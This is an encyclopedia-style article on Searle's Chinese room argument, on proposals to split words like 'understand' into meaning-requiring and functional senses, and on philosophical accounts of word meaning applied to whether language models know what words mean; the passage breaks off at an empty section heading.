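# Two senses of "think", "know", "understand" and "assert": with and without knowledge of meaning

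## Searle's argument and the proposal to split mental terms

In 1980 the American philosopher John Searle (1932–2025) published the Chinese room, a thought experiment against the idea that running the right computer program is enough to give a machine a mind. In it, a man who knows no Chinese follows written rules for handling Chinese characters and produces fluent answers to questions he cannot read. Searle held that a computer, like the man, does not know what any of its symbols mean, so it neither understands nor thinks.

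Critics have attacked nearly every part of this argument. One response leaves most of it unchallenged but distinguishes two senses of mental words such as "think", "know", "understand" and "assert". In the stronger sense, the word applies only to something that knows what the relevant words or symbols mean. In the weaker, functional sense, it applies because of what a state does in a system, whether or not the system knows what anything means. Someone who accepts this distinction can agree with Searle about the stronger sense and still hold that some computers think in the weaker one. Much of the present interest in the idea comes from language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, which now hold the kind of conversation that was hypothetical when Searle wrote.

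### The room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) considered software that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, a human reader will answer no, even though the story leaves this out. Schank's program could give the same answer because it contained a stored description of what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers concluded that the machine literally understood the story. Searle gave the name "strong AI" to the general view that a suitably programmed computer really has mental states. He did not object to "weak AI", the use of computers as tools for studying the mind.

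His test was to imagine doing the program's work himself. He sits in a locked room with a large batch of Chinese writing. He then receives a second batch, with rules in English for correlating it with the first. The rules identify the characters entirely by their shapes. A third batch comes with more English rules, which tell him what shapes to hand back in response to the ones he is given. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a "script", the second a "story", the third "questions", the shapes he hands back "answers", and the English rules "the program". After a while he gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers so good at writing them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's.

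The same people also pass him stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way. From outside, his English and Chinese answers look equally good. Searle says the difference is that he knows what the English sentences mean but not what the Chinese ones mean.

The man cannot tell Chinese writing from Japanese, or from meaningless squiggles, and he has no idea that any of the shapes stands for hamburgers. He does know English, though, and he understands the rules. *Symbol grounding in computational systems* (2025) treats this as an unnecessary concession by Searle, because a purely formal system does not understand instructions either and has no wish to learn Chinese, so a real computer lacks even the understanding that the man has.

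### The argument in premises

Ten years later, in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, Searle (1990) reduced the argument to three axioms: programs are formal, or syntactic; human minds have mental contents, or semantics; and syntax by itself neither constitutes semantics nor suffices for it. He concluded that programs neither constitute minds nor suffice for them.

Syntax here means the shapes of symbols and the rules for arranging them. Semantics is what the symbols mean or stand for. Logicians routinely keep the two apart. They first specify a set of symbols and rules for turning one string into another, and then separately say what the symbols stand for. A simple computer rule might be "print a 0, move one square to the left and erase a 1". A machine can carry it out even if nobody has decided what the 0s and 1s represent. If someone types in a request for the sum of 2 and 2, the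 machine prints "4", but on Searle's account the numeral has no meaning for the machine.

Philosophers say that a mental state with content has intentionality, meaning that it is about something. The term has no special connection with doing things on purpose. A belief that it is raining and a desire for chocolate have intentionality, but a vague anxiety about nothing in particular does not. A printed sentence is about something only because people read it that way, so Searle the philosopher separates the original intentionality of mental states from the derived intentionality of language. Philosophers also speak of as-if intentionality, which is only a manner of speaking, as when someone says that a thermostat thinks the room is cold. Searle holds that any intentionality a computer seems to have is in the minds of its programmers and users. Daniel Dennett rejects the distinction between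 original and derived intentionality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, he holds that all intentionality is derived, in people as much as in machines, because attributing it to anything is a way of predicting what that thing will do.

The three axioms do not mention knowledge, whereas the story of the room is all about what a man does not know. Searle passes from one to the other in a single line, where he glosses the third axiom by remarking that shuffling symbols is not enough to guarantee "knowledge of what they mean". It helps to rewrite the argument so that this knowledge has a place of its own:

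1. A computer, just by running a program, does nothing but manipulate symbols according to their shapes.
2. Manipulating symbols according to their shapes does not by itself give anything knowledge of what the symbols mean.
3. **Whatever does not know what its symbols mean does not understand, think or know anything by means of them.**
4. So nothing understands, thinks or knows just by running a program.

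Searle uses the room to support premise 2. Premise 3 is the step that matters for the proposal to split the words, but he spends much less time on it. He says he could never come to understand Chinese in the room because he could never learn what the symbols mean, then extends this result to perception, thinking and cognition in general. The nearest he comes to a defence is an example. When he thinks about the last presidential election, certain words go through his mind, and they are about the election only because he attaches meanings to them through his knowledge of English.

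Dennett objects to this part of the argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports, on the grounds that Searle confuses semantics with consciousness of semantics, either of which syntax might fail to produce. A machine's state could perhaps be about restaurants without the machine knowing that it is. If so, a machine could lack knowledge of meaning without lacking content (what a state is about, or represents as being so), and Searle needs more argument to get from the man's ignorance to a complete absence of thought.

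Searle's conclusion, that a program alone does not suffice for thinking, is narrower than many people assume. He thinks that machines can think, since brains are machines, and he leaves open whether something made of silicon could. To conclude that an actual computer understands nothing, he also needs the claim that the computer, as a computer, has nothing that the man in the room lacks.

Most of the famous replies do not dispute premise 3. Defenders of the systems reply agree that the man understands no Chinese, but they compare him to a computer's central processor and say that the whole system, including its rules, scratch paper and stores of symbols, does understand. Searle answers that the man could memorise everything and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not know what the Chinese word for hamburger means. Ned Block and David Cole reply that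 such a man would be more like two persons in one head, one who knows only English and one who knows only Chinese, so we can infer little about the Chinese speaker from the English speaker's ignorance. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026), a preprint, raises a different objection to the systems reply, that its defenders cannot say where in the system the understanding is or how to measure it.

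Supporters of the robot reply want to add cameras and limbs to the computer so that its symbols connect with the things they stand for. David Chalmers uses a parody to criticize the view that a computer is mere syntax. Recipes are syntactic, and syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, yet following a cake recipe produces a crumbly cake. Running a program, like baking a cake, is a physical process with physical effects.

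### From the rulebook to the language model

A language model has no rulebook like the one in Searle's story, where programmers wrote down which shape should follow which. Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that the text is first cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through many layers. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information from other tokens into each vector according to how relevant they are, so in "The student chose the class because it was easy" the vector for "it" can take up information from "class". The network then gives a probability for every token that could come next, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. During training, an algorithm sets the numbers that govern these calculations, called weights,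 by repeatedly adjusting them to improve the prediction of a corpus that may run to trillions of words. Nobody writes the weights, and they do not form a list of instructions for pairing one shape with another. Further training on sample conversations and on human rankings of answers turns this text-completer into an assistant, and the developers of the most advanced models also train them to write out a chain of reasoning before they answer.

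Searle did not think that a difference of this sort would help. In 1990 he answered critics who hoped that neural networks would escape his argument by imagining a "Chinese gym", a hall full of men who speak only English and who each do the work of one or more nodes in the network. None of them learns any Chinese. A serial machine can also compute anything that a parallel machine can, so one man with a pencil could work through a language model's arithmetic, given an absurd amount of time, without learning anything about the tokens. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland, who debated him in the same magazine, suggested that a big enough gym might have mental features that no single man in it has, just as a brain has features that no neuron has. Searle agreed that this was possible but denied that it would have anything to do with computation.

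A cruder argument often appears alongside Searle's: developers train language models to predict the next token, so predicting tokens is all the models do, so they cannot reason. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy, because it confuses the objective that shaped a system with a full description of what the system does. They are right about the fallacy, but Searle does not commit it, because his second premise is about computation of any kind, whatever the training objective. Researchers dispute whether that premise is true of language models. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, counts five standard positions on whether the models show semantic understanding, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as "deeply divided".

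### Splitting the words

The proposal to split the mental words makes it possible to set that dispute aside for a moment and ask about premise 3. Let *understand-M* stand for the meaning-requiring sense and *understand-F* for the functional one. (The letters are a convenience and not established notation.) Then:

- A system understands-M a sentence only if it knows what the words in the sentence mean.
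- A system understands-F a sentence if it has a state that does the work of understanding, for instance by enabling it to answer questions about the sentence and draw inferences from it, whether or not it knows what any word means.

"Think", "know" and "assert" divide in the same way. The definition above does not specify which functions a state has to perform, and proposals differ a good deal on this.

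Premise 3 can be read with either the M-words or the F-words. On the first reading, it is true by definition that whatever does not know what its symbols mean does not understand-M, think-M or know-M anything by means of them. But not knowing what the symbols mean does not rule out understanding-F, thinking-F or knowing-F, because the functional sense does not depend on knowledge of meaning. So the first two premises, even if true, show only that nothing understands-M, thinks-M or knows-M just by running a program. Anyone who concludes that computers do not think in any sense has used "think" in two senses. To rule out thinking-F, a critic would have to look at what a given system's states do.

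Schank explained in 1978 that when he said his restaurant program could "understand" a story, he meant that it could build a linked causal chain representing what took place in the story. A program can satisfy this functional definition while knowing nothing about hamburgers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that by 2015 Schank had backed away from such weak senses of "understand" and was saying that no computer can understand what you tell it. He could hold both views without contradiction, provided that the later remark is about understanding-M.

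"Know" can be split in the same way. A room that passes for a Chinese speaker must be able to say, in Chinese, what four times thirty-seven is, and likewise for any other numbers. There are infinitely many such questions, so a finite rulebook cannot list all the answers and must contain a method for working them out. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* counts a finite mechanism that generalises in this way as knowing. Searle could agree that the book contains the method and still deny that anyone in the room knows what the numerals mean.

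The split has no canonical statement in this general form, but there are several different proposals related to it. Chalmers describes "generalized propositional attitudes", which are states like belief and desire that lack some features of their human versions. He also describes quasi-belief, which a system has if its behaviour can be interpreted as believing something, whether or not it really believes it. Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein look for "belief-like" representations inside the network. A fictionalist says only that it is useful to pretend that the model has beliefs. This hardly gives "believe" a second sense, since pretending that the model believes something does not make the sentence true in any sense.

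A claim about words is also easily confused with a claim about minds. The first is that a word such as "understand" has two senses, so that "The model understands the question" can be true in one and false in the other. The second is that some kinds of mental state require knowledge of word meanings and others do not, which could be true even if every mental word had exactly one sense. For example, a dog may run to its bowl because it believes there is food there. It can believe this without knowing what "food" or "bowl" means, and nobody needs a special weak sense of "believe" to describe it. Understanding the English sentence "There is food in the bowl" seems to be a different kind of state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a similar possibility, a fancy robot with the beliefs and desires of a dog but no understanding of language.

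Either claim would weaken premise 3. If the words are ambiguous, the premise is true on one reading and unsupported on the other. If there are two kinds of state, the premise may be true of understanding a sentence but false of believing or thinking, in which case Searle was too quick to extend his result from Chinese to cognition in general. A person can accept one claim and reject the other, and the two require different evidence. Someone who says that "understand" has a functional sense has to show that people use the word literally in that sense, or give a reason for introducing it. Someone who says that belief needs no knowledge of word meanings has to show that a computer can have the kind of state that the dog has.

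The dog is not a problem for Searle. He finds it natural to attribute intentionality to dogs and apes, partly because their behaviour makes no sense without it and partly because they are made of the same sort of stuff as people. This is why premise 3 has to include the words "by means of them". The dog has eyes, a nose and an appetite, so it can have beliefs without using symbols. On Searle's view a computer has only symbols, so a defender of the two-kinds claim still has to explain what would make a computer's state a belief about food.

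## What knowing the meaning of a word requires

The sense that requires knowledge of meaning is only as clear as the idea of knowing what a word means, which Searle never explains. He relies on the contrast between the man's English and his Chinese, which readers can check against their own experience. Philosophers have explained this difference in several ways. Each explanation implies a different test for a computer, and the man in the room comes much closer to passing some of these tests than others.

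Some accounts are about what a speaker knows when she knows a word, such as which things it stands for. Others are about the form her knowledge takes, which might be a fact she could state, a skill or a conscious experience. Accounts of these two kinds can be compatible. A philosopher can hold, for example, both that a speaker knows the conditions under which sentences are true and that this knowledge is a skill.

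### Knowing what would make a sentence true

Someone who understands "The hamburger is burned" knows how things would have to be for the sentence to be true, even if she doesn't know whether it is. Many philosophers think that understanding a sentence is mainly a matter of knowing these truth conditions. On this view, to know what a word means is to know what it contributes to the truth conditions of the sentences it appears in.

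Davidson (1967), in *Truth and Meaning*, wanted to explain how the meanings of sentences depend on the meanings of words. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains, the puzzle is that speakers have limited minds and yet can understand indefinitely many sentences, most of which they have never met before. An obvious first move is to assign each word some object as its meaning. Davidson found that this explains nothing. If someone asks what "Theaetetus flies" means, it is no help to hear that its meaning is whatever the meaning of "flies" yields when combined with the meaning of "Theaetetus". He did better with a miniature theory of phrases that pick out people:

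- "Annette" refers to Annette.
- If an expression refers to someone, "the father of" followed by that expression refers to that person's father.

These two rules settle whom "the father of Annette" refers to, and "the father of the father of Annette", and so on without end. They do so without mentioning any object that "the father of" stands for. A theory of truth does the same for a whole language. Its rules for individual words together yield, for every sentence, a statement of the form

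*s* is true if and only if *p*,

where *s* picks out the sentence and *p* gives its truth condition. For the German sentence "Schnee ist weiss", the result should be that it is true if and only if snow is white. Davidson held that to know what it is for any sentence of a language to be true is, in one good sense, to understand the language.

Questions and orders are neither true nor false, but the account can cover them by using the logician Gottlob Frege's distinction between sense and force. In *Conocimiento práctico y conocimiento del lenguaje*, a Spanish version of the lecture "What Do I Know When I Know a Language?", Dummett (1978) explains that "They have a daughter" and "Do they have a daughter?" have the same sense and differ only in force. The sense is the state of affairs that both sentences describe. The force is what the speaker does with the description, such as asserting that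 it is correct or asking whether it is. A hearer has to grasp both sense and force, and a single account of sense in terms of truth works for every kind of utterance.

Davidson raised the best-known difficulty. Since snow is white and grass is green, "Snow is white" is true if and only if grass is green. Yet someone who knew only this about the English sentence would think it was about grass. Davidson answered that a theory has to get the right result for every sentence on the basis of its structure, and a rule that linked "snow" with grass would give the wrong result for "Snow melts in the sun". Soames (1992) agreed that a theory would count as a theory of meaning if knowing it were enough for understanding the language, but he found it hard to see how a theory of truth could meet that condition. A person could know any number of true statements of Davidson's form without knowing which of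 them reveal what the sentences mean.

A person can even know what a whole sentence means without understanding it. *Language Understanding and Knowledge of Meaning* (Green 2009) gives an example in which a reliable source tells you that a certain sentence of Hopi means that some alligators are bigger than most footballs. You then know what the sentence means, but you do not understand it, because you do not know how its words combine to mean this. The man in the room would be in the same position if someone gave him an English translation of one of the questions.

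### Being able to use the word

Dummett also asks what form a speaker's knowledge could take. We can explain a person's grasp of a second language by saying that she can translate it into her mother tongue and that she understands her mother tongue. This explains her grasp of the second language only because translating does not itself require understanding. Two years before Searle published the Chinese room argument, Dummett remarked that a person, or a skilfully programmed computer, could in principle translate between two languages without understanding either.

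The same explanation fails for the mother tongue. A translator who associates a word with a foreign word can produce the foreign word on request, but a speaker who associates a word with a concept can do nothing that corresponds to producing the bare concept. A mental image may come to mind when she hears the word, but that doesn't explain the association, because we would still have to say what makes it an image of that concept. Dummett concludes that the association can only be her ability to use the word in a certain way. He traces the idea to Frege and to Ludwig Wittgenstein, who summed it up in his later work with the slogan that meaning is use.

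The Chinese room looks like a counterexample to the use account, since the man uses Chinese characters correctly without knowing what they mean. A defender of the account can reply that answering written questions is a small part of what speakers do with words. The man cannot order lunch or warn anyone about a fire in Chinese, or follow instructions written in it. This is a good reply, but it depends on a broad notion of use. The defender has to say which uses are essential, since a paralysed speaker who can only blink out answers to questions still knows what her words mean.

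Dummett held that knowing a language takes both skill and implicit knowledge of its rules. This knowledge guides what speakers say, although they may be unable to put it into words. Stephen Stich objected to a similar claim about the rules of grammar. According to Boucher and Gold (2002), he argued that it is odd to say people know these rules, because only linguists have ever been aware of them and some competent speakers could never come to understand them. *Can, or Should, Dummett Solve the Delivery Problem?* argues that Dummett's account cannot explain how implicit knowledge of general rules leads a hearer to know what someone has just said.

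### Connecting words with things

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad introduced the symbol grounding problem, which asks how a system's symbols can mean something to the system itself, and not just to the people who read them. He compared it to learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. You could look up one string of characters after another without ever discovering what any of them meant. He proposed connecting some of the symbols to the world through the senses. A system that can recognize horses and stripes by sight can then learn from words alone that a zebra is a horse with stripes.

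Harnad (2024) still defends this view in *Language Writ Large*, a published conversation with GPT-4. He uses "direct grounding" for the connection through sensing and acting, and says that indirect grounding, through words, depends on it. Only words that stand for something need grounding, and he puts these at 95 per cent or more of the vocabulary. You can point to a cat but not to an "if", which has only a grammatical use. Harnad also thinks that Searle's argument does not extend to grounded systems. Searle can take the place of a program that only converses, but not of a robot, because seeing and grasping are physical processes and not just steps that anyone could work through on paper.

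The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated the idea in 2020 with a well-known thought experiment. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it learns from statistical patterns in the messages to predict how one islander will reply to the other. Then it cuts the cable and poses as that islander. It manages small talk, and when the other islander describes a coconut catapult she has invented, it gets by with the kind of praise that followed similar messages. Then a bear attacks her, and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus cannot help, because it does not know what sticks or bears are. Bender and Koller concluded that a system that learns only from the form of language, with nothing outside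 language to relate it to, cannot learn meaning. By "meaning" they meant the relation between words and what speakers intend to communicate with them, though philosophers dispute whether a speaker's intentions determine what an utterance means.

The story persuades partly because the octopus fails to give useful advice about the bear. An octopus that gave excellent advice would be a harder case, and researchers now have evidence from inside language models about how much a system can learn from text. Whatever this evidence shows, the grounding account must also specify what kind of connection between a word and the world is needed. Hilary Putnam pointed out that he could not tell an elm from a beech, yet when he said "elm" he was talking about elms, thanks to other speakers who could tell them apart. If a link through other people is enough, the Chinese symbols in the room already have one,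 since Chinese speakers use them to talk about hamburgers. But the man in the room still does not know what the symbols mean, so the connection has to be available to the speaker. Yet if it must always run through the speaker's own senses, people do not know what many of their words mean. Harnad's indirect grounding offers a middle way, since Putnam at least knew that an elm is a tree and had seen trees.

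### The part a word plays in reasoning

Nobody can point to an "and", so it is natural to look for its meaning in the inferences it allows. You may infer A and also infer B from "A and B", and you may infer "A and B" from A and B taken separately. Someone who can make these inferences seems to know all there is to know about the word. Philosophers such as Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom extend this account to all words. On their view, knowing what "hamburger" means is knowing what follows from calling something a hamburger and what would justify calling it one.

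Brandom contrasts a child who says "That's red" with a parrot that squawks the same words whenever it sees something red. He thinks the parrot does not know what the words mean, because it does not take "That's red" to support "That's coloured" or to rule out "That's green". If he is right, a reliable link between a word and a thing is not enough for knowledge of meaning, even when the link depends on the speaker's own sight.

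However, inferences alone can leave the meaning of a word open. If A is to the left of B, then B is to the right of A. If A is to the left of B and B is to the left of C, then A is to the left of C. Both inferences stay valid if "left" and "right" are exchanged throughout, so someone who had mastered them might still not know which word meant which direction. Sellars allowed for this by counting the moves from perception into language and from language into action as part of a word's role. On his account, a speaker must also be able to do things like turn left when asked. This solves the problem by bringing back a form of grounding. It remains unclear which inferences a speaker has to master. A zoologist can infer far more from "That is a whale" than a child can, though both seem to know what "whale" means.

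The rulebook must somehow capture inferences of this kind for the man to give the right answer about the burned hamburger. But he does not know that one string of characters is a reason for another, only that his rules require him to hand back the second string.

### Conscious grasp

English sentences make sense to the man in the room as soon as he reads them, which suggests that he lacks a conscious grasp of the meaning in Chinese. Harnad partly agrees, saying that it feels like something to understand that the cat is on the mat, and that Searle showed this feeling to be absent when he imagined running the program. Harnad treats the feeling as a requirement separate from grounding, but admits that we have no idea why a fully grounded robot would need it. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski, quoted in Grimm's *Is Understanding a Species of Knowledge* (2006), makes a stronger claim about understanding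 in general, that nobody can understand something without understanding that they understand it.

A reader can have a vivid sense of understanding a sentence and still be wrong about what it means, though. Green gives the example "No brain trauma is too minor to ignore". Most people take it as sensible advice to pay attention to every brain trauma. But it means that we should ignore them all, just as "No brain trauma is too minor to treat" means that we should treat them all.

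Knowledge of meaning does not come and go with experience. Green distinguishes the ability to understand a sentence from understanding it on a particular occasion. He says he has been able to understand "My hovercraft is full of eels" since he was about five, although he first heard it as a teenager. Dummett doubts that even using a sentence on a particular occasion requires a special inner event. If he stops in the street and says he has forgotten the address, knowing the language and saying the words are enough for him to have had that thought.

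Krzanowski (2025), in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, argues that being conscious would not be enough for a language model to mean what it said. He asks us to imagine someone who copies Egyptian hieroglyphs without knowing what they mean. The copier is conscious and draws the signs on purpose, but is not communicating the message an Egyptologist might read in them. Consciousness and purposeful action together are therefore not enough for meaning. He thinks that a system also needs states that can be correct or incorrect for the system itself, as a belief can, and that it must be answerable to how things are.

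The example supports his limited conclusion, but so did the man in the room, who is also awake and follows his rules deliberately. It is less of a problem for someone who thinks that knowing a word's meaning requires a conscious grasp of that meaning in particular, because the copier is conscious of the shapes and of his own hand but not of what the signs stand for. However, this view requires the grasp to be conscious without explaining what grasping a meaning is, which is what we wanted to explain.

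### Whether understanding needs knowledge

Most discussions of the room take for granted that to understand a word is to know what it means. Dean Pettit attacked this assumption in the journal *Mind* in 2002. In his doctoral thesis, *Understanding language* (2003), he calls it the epistemic view, on which a speaker understands an expression if and only if she knows that it means what it does. He denies that such knowledge is necessary for understanding.

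Suppose you look at a stopped clock that shows three, and it happens to be three. Your belief about the time is true and you have a reason for it, but most philosophers would say that you do not know the time, because you were right by luck. Pettit claims that being right by luck does not rule out understanding. In his main example, which Green retells, a traveller in Germany asks an old man on a bench what the word "Krankenschwester" means. "It means nurse", says the old man with an air of authority. He is right, but he is senile, speaks no English, and says the same thing to every tourist he meets. The traveller therefore does not know that the word means nurse. Yet if someone now tells him "Die Krankenschwester ist nett", he will correctly take her to be saying that the nurse is nice. According to Pettit, he has come to understand the word.

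Brogaard (2024), in *The rational roles of experiences of utterance meanings*, describes two more of Pettit's cases. In one, brain surgery has scrambled your understanding of slightly more than half of your mass nouns. "Mud" now seems to you to mean pudding, but "pasta" still seems to mean pasta. You know about the damage but not which words it affects, so you have no good reason to trust yourself on "pasta". Still, when a friend suggests pasta for dinner, you seem to understand her. In the other case, the surgery is a hoax. Scientists show you fake scars and hire actors to talk about eating mud for lunch, until you firmly believe that mass nouns do not mean what they seem to mean. When someone asks for juice, you no longer believe she wants juice. Pettit thinks you still understand the word, because your competence in English is unchanged. If so, understanding a word does not even require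 a belief about what it means.

Brian Weatherson and Adam Sennett accept that the traveller understands "Krankenschwester" but say that he knows what it means too. They argue that if two Germans bet on whether he knew, the one who said yes should win. Green says that the traveller neither knows what the word means nor understands it. He argues that someone who correctly guesses the number of jelly beans in a jar does not understand how many there are, even if she goes on to answer every question about the number correctly. Green also imagines winning a mysterious gadget in a raffle and finding a slip of paper that tells him to attach it to the power meter on his bicycle. If the makers wrote the slip, he understands what to do with the gadget. If the senile old man put it there, and puts the same slip on every gadget he finds, Green is disposed to do the same thing but does not understand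 what to do until he tries it and it works. He thinks the traveller comes to understand "Krankenschwester" after a few conversations in which nobody corrects him.

Green has a reasonable answer to the nurse case, since intuitions about a word learned a minute ago are not very firm. His argument is much weaker against the juice case. The speaker in that case learned "juice" in the ordinary way and has used it successfully for years, so her competence is not a matter of luck. The scientists have taken away only her confidence. A defender of the epistemic view would have to say that she still knows what the word means, even though she sincerely believes it means something else.

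Ginet (2010), in *Reply to Comesaña*, holds that someone who understands what a sentence says must know some truth of the form "what it says is that...", but that someone can believe what a sentence says without knowing any such truth. Ginet finds this difference hard to explain, but says that people use the words this way.

Brogaard doubts that we can show understanding requires knowledge by saying that speakers know how to use words, even if they do not always know what the words mean, because similar cases arise for skills. In one, Penny repairs her own tap and several of her neighbours' by following a manual that a monkey produced by stepping at random on a typewriter. She seems to know how to fix taps, though luck rules out her knowing that this is the way to fix them. So either knowing how is not a kind of factual knowledge, or Penny acquires it only once she has fixed a tap. Brogaard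 thinks that Pettit's cases favour an account of understanding in terms of ability.

Pettit compares understanding speech to perception in *On the Epistemology and Psychology of Speech Comprehension* (2010). He argues that fluent speakers simply hear what others say, just as we see that there is a desk in front of us. Seeing the desk gives us a reason to believe it is there, but nobody asks us to justify seeing it. Similarly, competence in a language can justify our beliefs about what people say without needing justification itself.

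If Pettit is right, the definition of understand-M is too demanding even for people, who sometimes understand words without strictly knowing what they mean. We could repair the definition by replacing "knows what the words mean" with "grasps what the words mean", where a grasp can be an ability or a way of hearing words. The man in the room would still not meet it, since he does not experience Chinese as meaningful and cannot interpret a word of it. But a critic could no longer show that a computer fails to understand just by showing that it has no justified beliefs about what its words mean.

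### The accounts applied to the room

The man's position depends on the account, and on two of them the answer turns on how strictly we read the requirement.

| Account | What a speaker needs | Does the man meet it for Chinese? |
|---|---|---|
| Truth conditions | Knowledge of how things must be for sentences containing the word to be true | No. His rules mention only shapes, so he cannot tell what would make any Chinese sentence true. |
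| Practical ability | The ability to use the word correctly | Yes, if written replies are enough. No, if use includes making requests of his own and acting on what he reads. |
| Grounding | A link between the word and things, made through the senses or through other words that have such a link | No. Chinese speakers outside can link the symbols to things, but he cannot. |
| Inferential role | Mastery of what follows from sentences containing the word and what supports them | Only if handing back the right conclusions is enough. He does not recognise them as conclusions. |
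| Conscious grasp | Awareness of what the word means | No. He is aware only of the shapes and the rules. |
| Pettit's view | An ability to perceive what people say with the word, with or without knowledge of its meaning | No. The characters look to him like squiggles. |

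## Whether language models know what words mean

If language models know what words mean, saying that they "think" or "understand" doesn't require a weaker sense of those words. Searle's premise that understanding requires knowledge of meaning could be true, and the models would meet that requirement. Philosophers have argued that language models cannot know what words mean because of the way they process text. Since 2025, researchers have been able to check some of these arguments by examining and altering what happens inside the networks.

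### The argument from tokens

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a language model lacks even implicit beliefs about what words mean. This is a modest standard, because an implicit belief, like Dummett's implicit knowledge, only has to show in what a speaker does. They hold that a speaker's implicit beliefs about meaning consist in a system of concepts that corresponds to the expressions she understands and models what each expression contributes to the truth of a sentence. In their example, a woman called Sita has separate concepts for the flying mammal and the piece of sports equipment, though English calls both a "bat".

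Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin their case against the models with tokens. A common method of dividing text into tokens starts from single characters and repeatedly merges sequences that often occur together. When trained on English text, it will probably make tokens of "ee" and "ea" but not "aa". Because the merges depend on frequency, a token need not be a word or a meaningful part of one. They conclude that the model loses even the information about which units have meanings.

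They are right that this procedure ignores meaning. But the merging usually continues until the list has tens of thousands of entries, and by then most common words, including "bat", have their own token. Rarer words are split into pieces that the network has to combine. Infants face a similar problem, because the sounds in "bat" mean nothing separately and fluent speech has no gaps to show where words begin and end. A network can still learn from badly divided input, although it is harder.

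Hattiangadi and Schoubye add that the transformer, the type of network behind language models, can also learn from images, brain scans or protein sequences. They infer that it has no way of knowing whether its vectors encode sentences, amino acids or the brain activity of a fish. That is true of an untrained transformer, and roughly true of nerve cells, which carry much the same electrical pulses whether the signal began in the eye or the ear. The important question is whether a trained network has states that distinguish one kind of input from another, and we can't settle this from the design alone.

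### "Bat" in a transformer

The next step in the argument is that a model encodes "bat" in the same vector whether the word refers to a mammal or to sports equipment. If so, nothing in the model corresponds to Sita's two concepts. The vector that enters the network is the same in both cases, but the vectors the network then computes are different.

Compare the prompts "In the cave we saw a bat" and "At baseball practice we saw a bat". In both cases the model looks up the token "bat" in a table and finds the same list of numbers. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, call this list the initial embedding, and distinguish it from the contextual embeddings that the layers produce. If *x*ᵢ is the vector at position *i*, an attention step replaces it, in simplified form, with

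*x*ᵢ + Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ *W* *x*ⱼ,

where the sum runs over the token at *i* and all earlier ones. *W* is a table of learned weights. The numbers *a*ᵢⱼ add up to 1 and determine how much the vector at *i* takes from each position *j*. The network calculates them afresh for every text, so "bat" can take a lot from "cave" in one prompt and from "baseball" in the other.

Suppose vectors had only two numbers, the first high for animals and the second high for sport, and "bat" started at (0.5, 0.5). If attention added (0.4, 0) from "cave", the result would be (0.9, 0.5). If it added (0, 0.4) from "baseball", the result would be (0.5, 0.9). Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, most of which don't have such a clear interpretation, and the network repeats this step in every layer.

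These models let a token draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so only context that comes before a word can affect the word's vectors. In "A bat is stuck in the window", nothing before "bat" indicates which kind of bat is meant, but a person who hears the sentence without other context lacks that information too. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also discuss a chatbot that is asked whether any mammals can fly and answers that a bat can. They say there is no fact about what "bat" means in this answer. Whether or not they are right, the single input vector for "bat" doesn't support their conclusion, because the vectors the model later computes for the word can include information from the question.

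Experiments show that trained models use context in this way. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) tested the Pythia family of models on pairs of phrases such as "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". It measured how far apart the two vectors for "lamb" were and compared this with people's judgments of how closely related the two uses are. In the smallest model, with 14 million weights, one attention unit gave an average of 0.76 of its attention to the word that settled the sense, about 3.7 standard deviations above the average for the model's attention units. During training, the attention that this unit and a neighbouring one gave to that word rose and fell with the model's success at telling the senses apart.

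*Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) studied three models of very different sizes, GPT-2-Small, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B. According to the summary in *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026), the vectors for a word's two senses are furthest apart in the middle layers and converge by the last layers, even though the models' predictions keep diverging. Experiments that transplanted vectors from one run into another and disabled layers confirmed the pattern. A critic who looked only at the first or last layers could easily conclude that a model has one vector for both senses.

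The same mistake affects their example of the name "Muhammad". They suggest that if a model's single vector for the name comes mainly from texts about a famous boxer, the model will refer to the boxer even when it tells a customer named Muhammad his credit score. But a model that has just processed the customer's account details has a different vector for the name by the middle of the network.

Having two vectors for an ambiguous word still does not amount to having two concepts. The man in the Chinese room could learn to sort the occurrences of an ambiguous character into two piles by looking at the characters around it, without knowing what it meant in either pile. Hattiangadi and Schoubye make a similar point when they observe that any set of vectors can be interpreted in infinitely many ways. The failure of the "bat" argument does not affect this objection, which is much harder to answer.

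### What training leaves open

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that because models learn to predict tokens throughout training, any implicit beliefs they have are about which tokens tend to go together. This argument comes close to what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye support it by describing the processing itself. In their example, someone asks Sita how to get from the New York neighbourhood of Jackson Heights to New York University. She works out which places the names refer to, remembers where the F train stops, and answers. A model, they say, has no memories about Jackson Heights to consult, so it calculates how strongly tokens are related and picks the next one, partly at random.

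The randomness is minor, because engineers can turn down the setting that controls it, called temperature, to zero without giving the model any new knowledge. The claim about memory is more important because it predicts that researchers who trace how a model gets from a question to an answer will find only relations between tokens, and nothing that represents an unmentioned place or thing.

### Experiments on internal concepts

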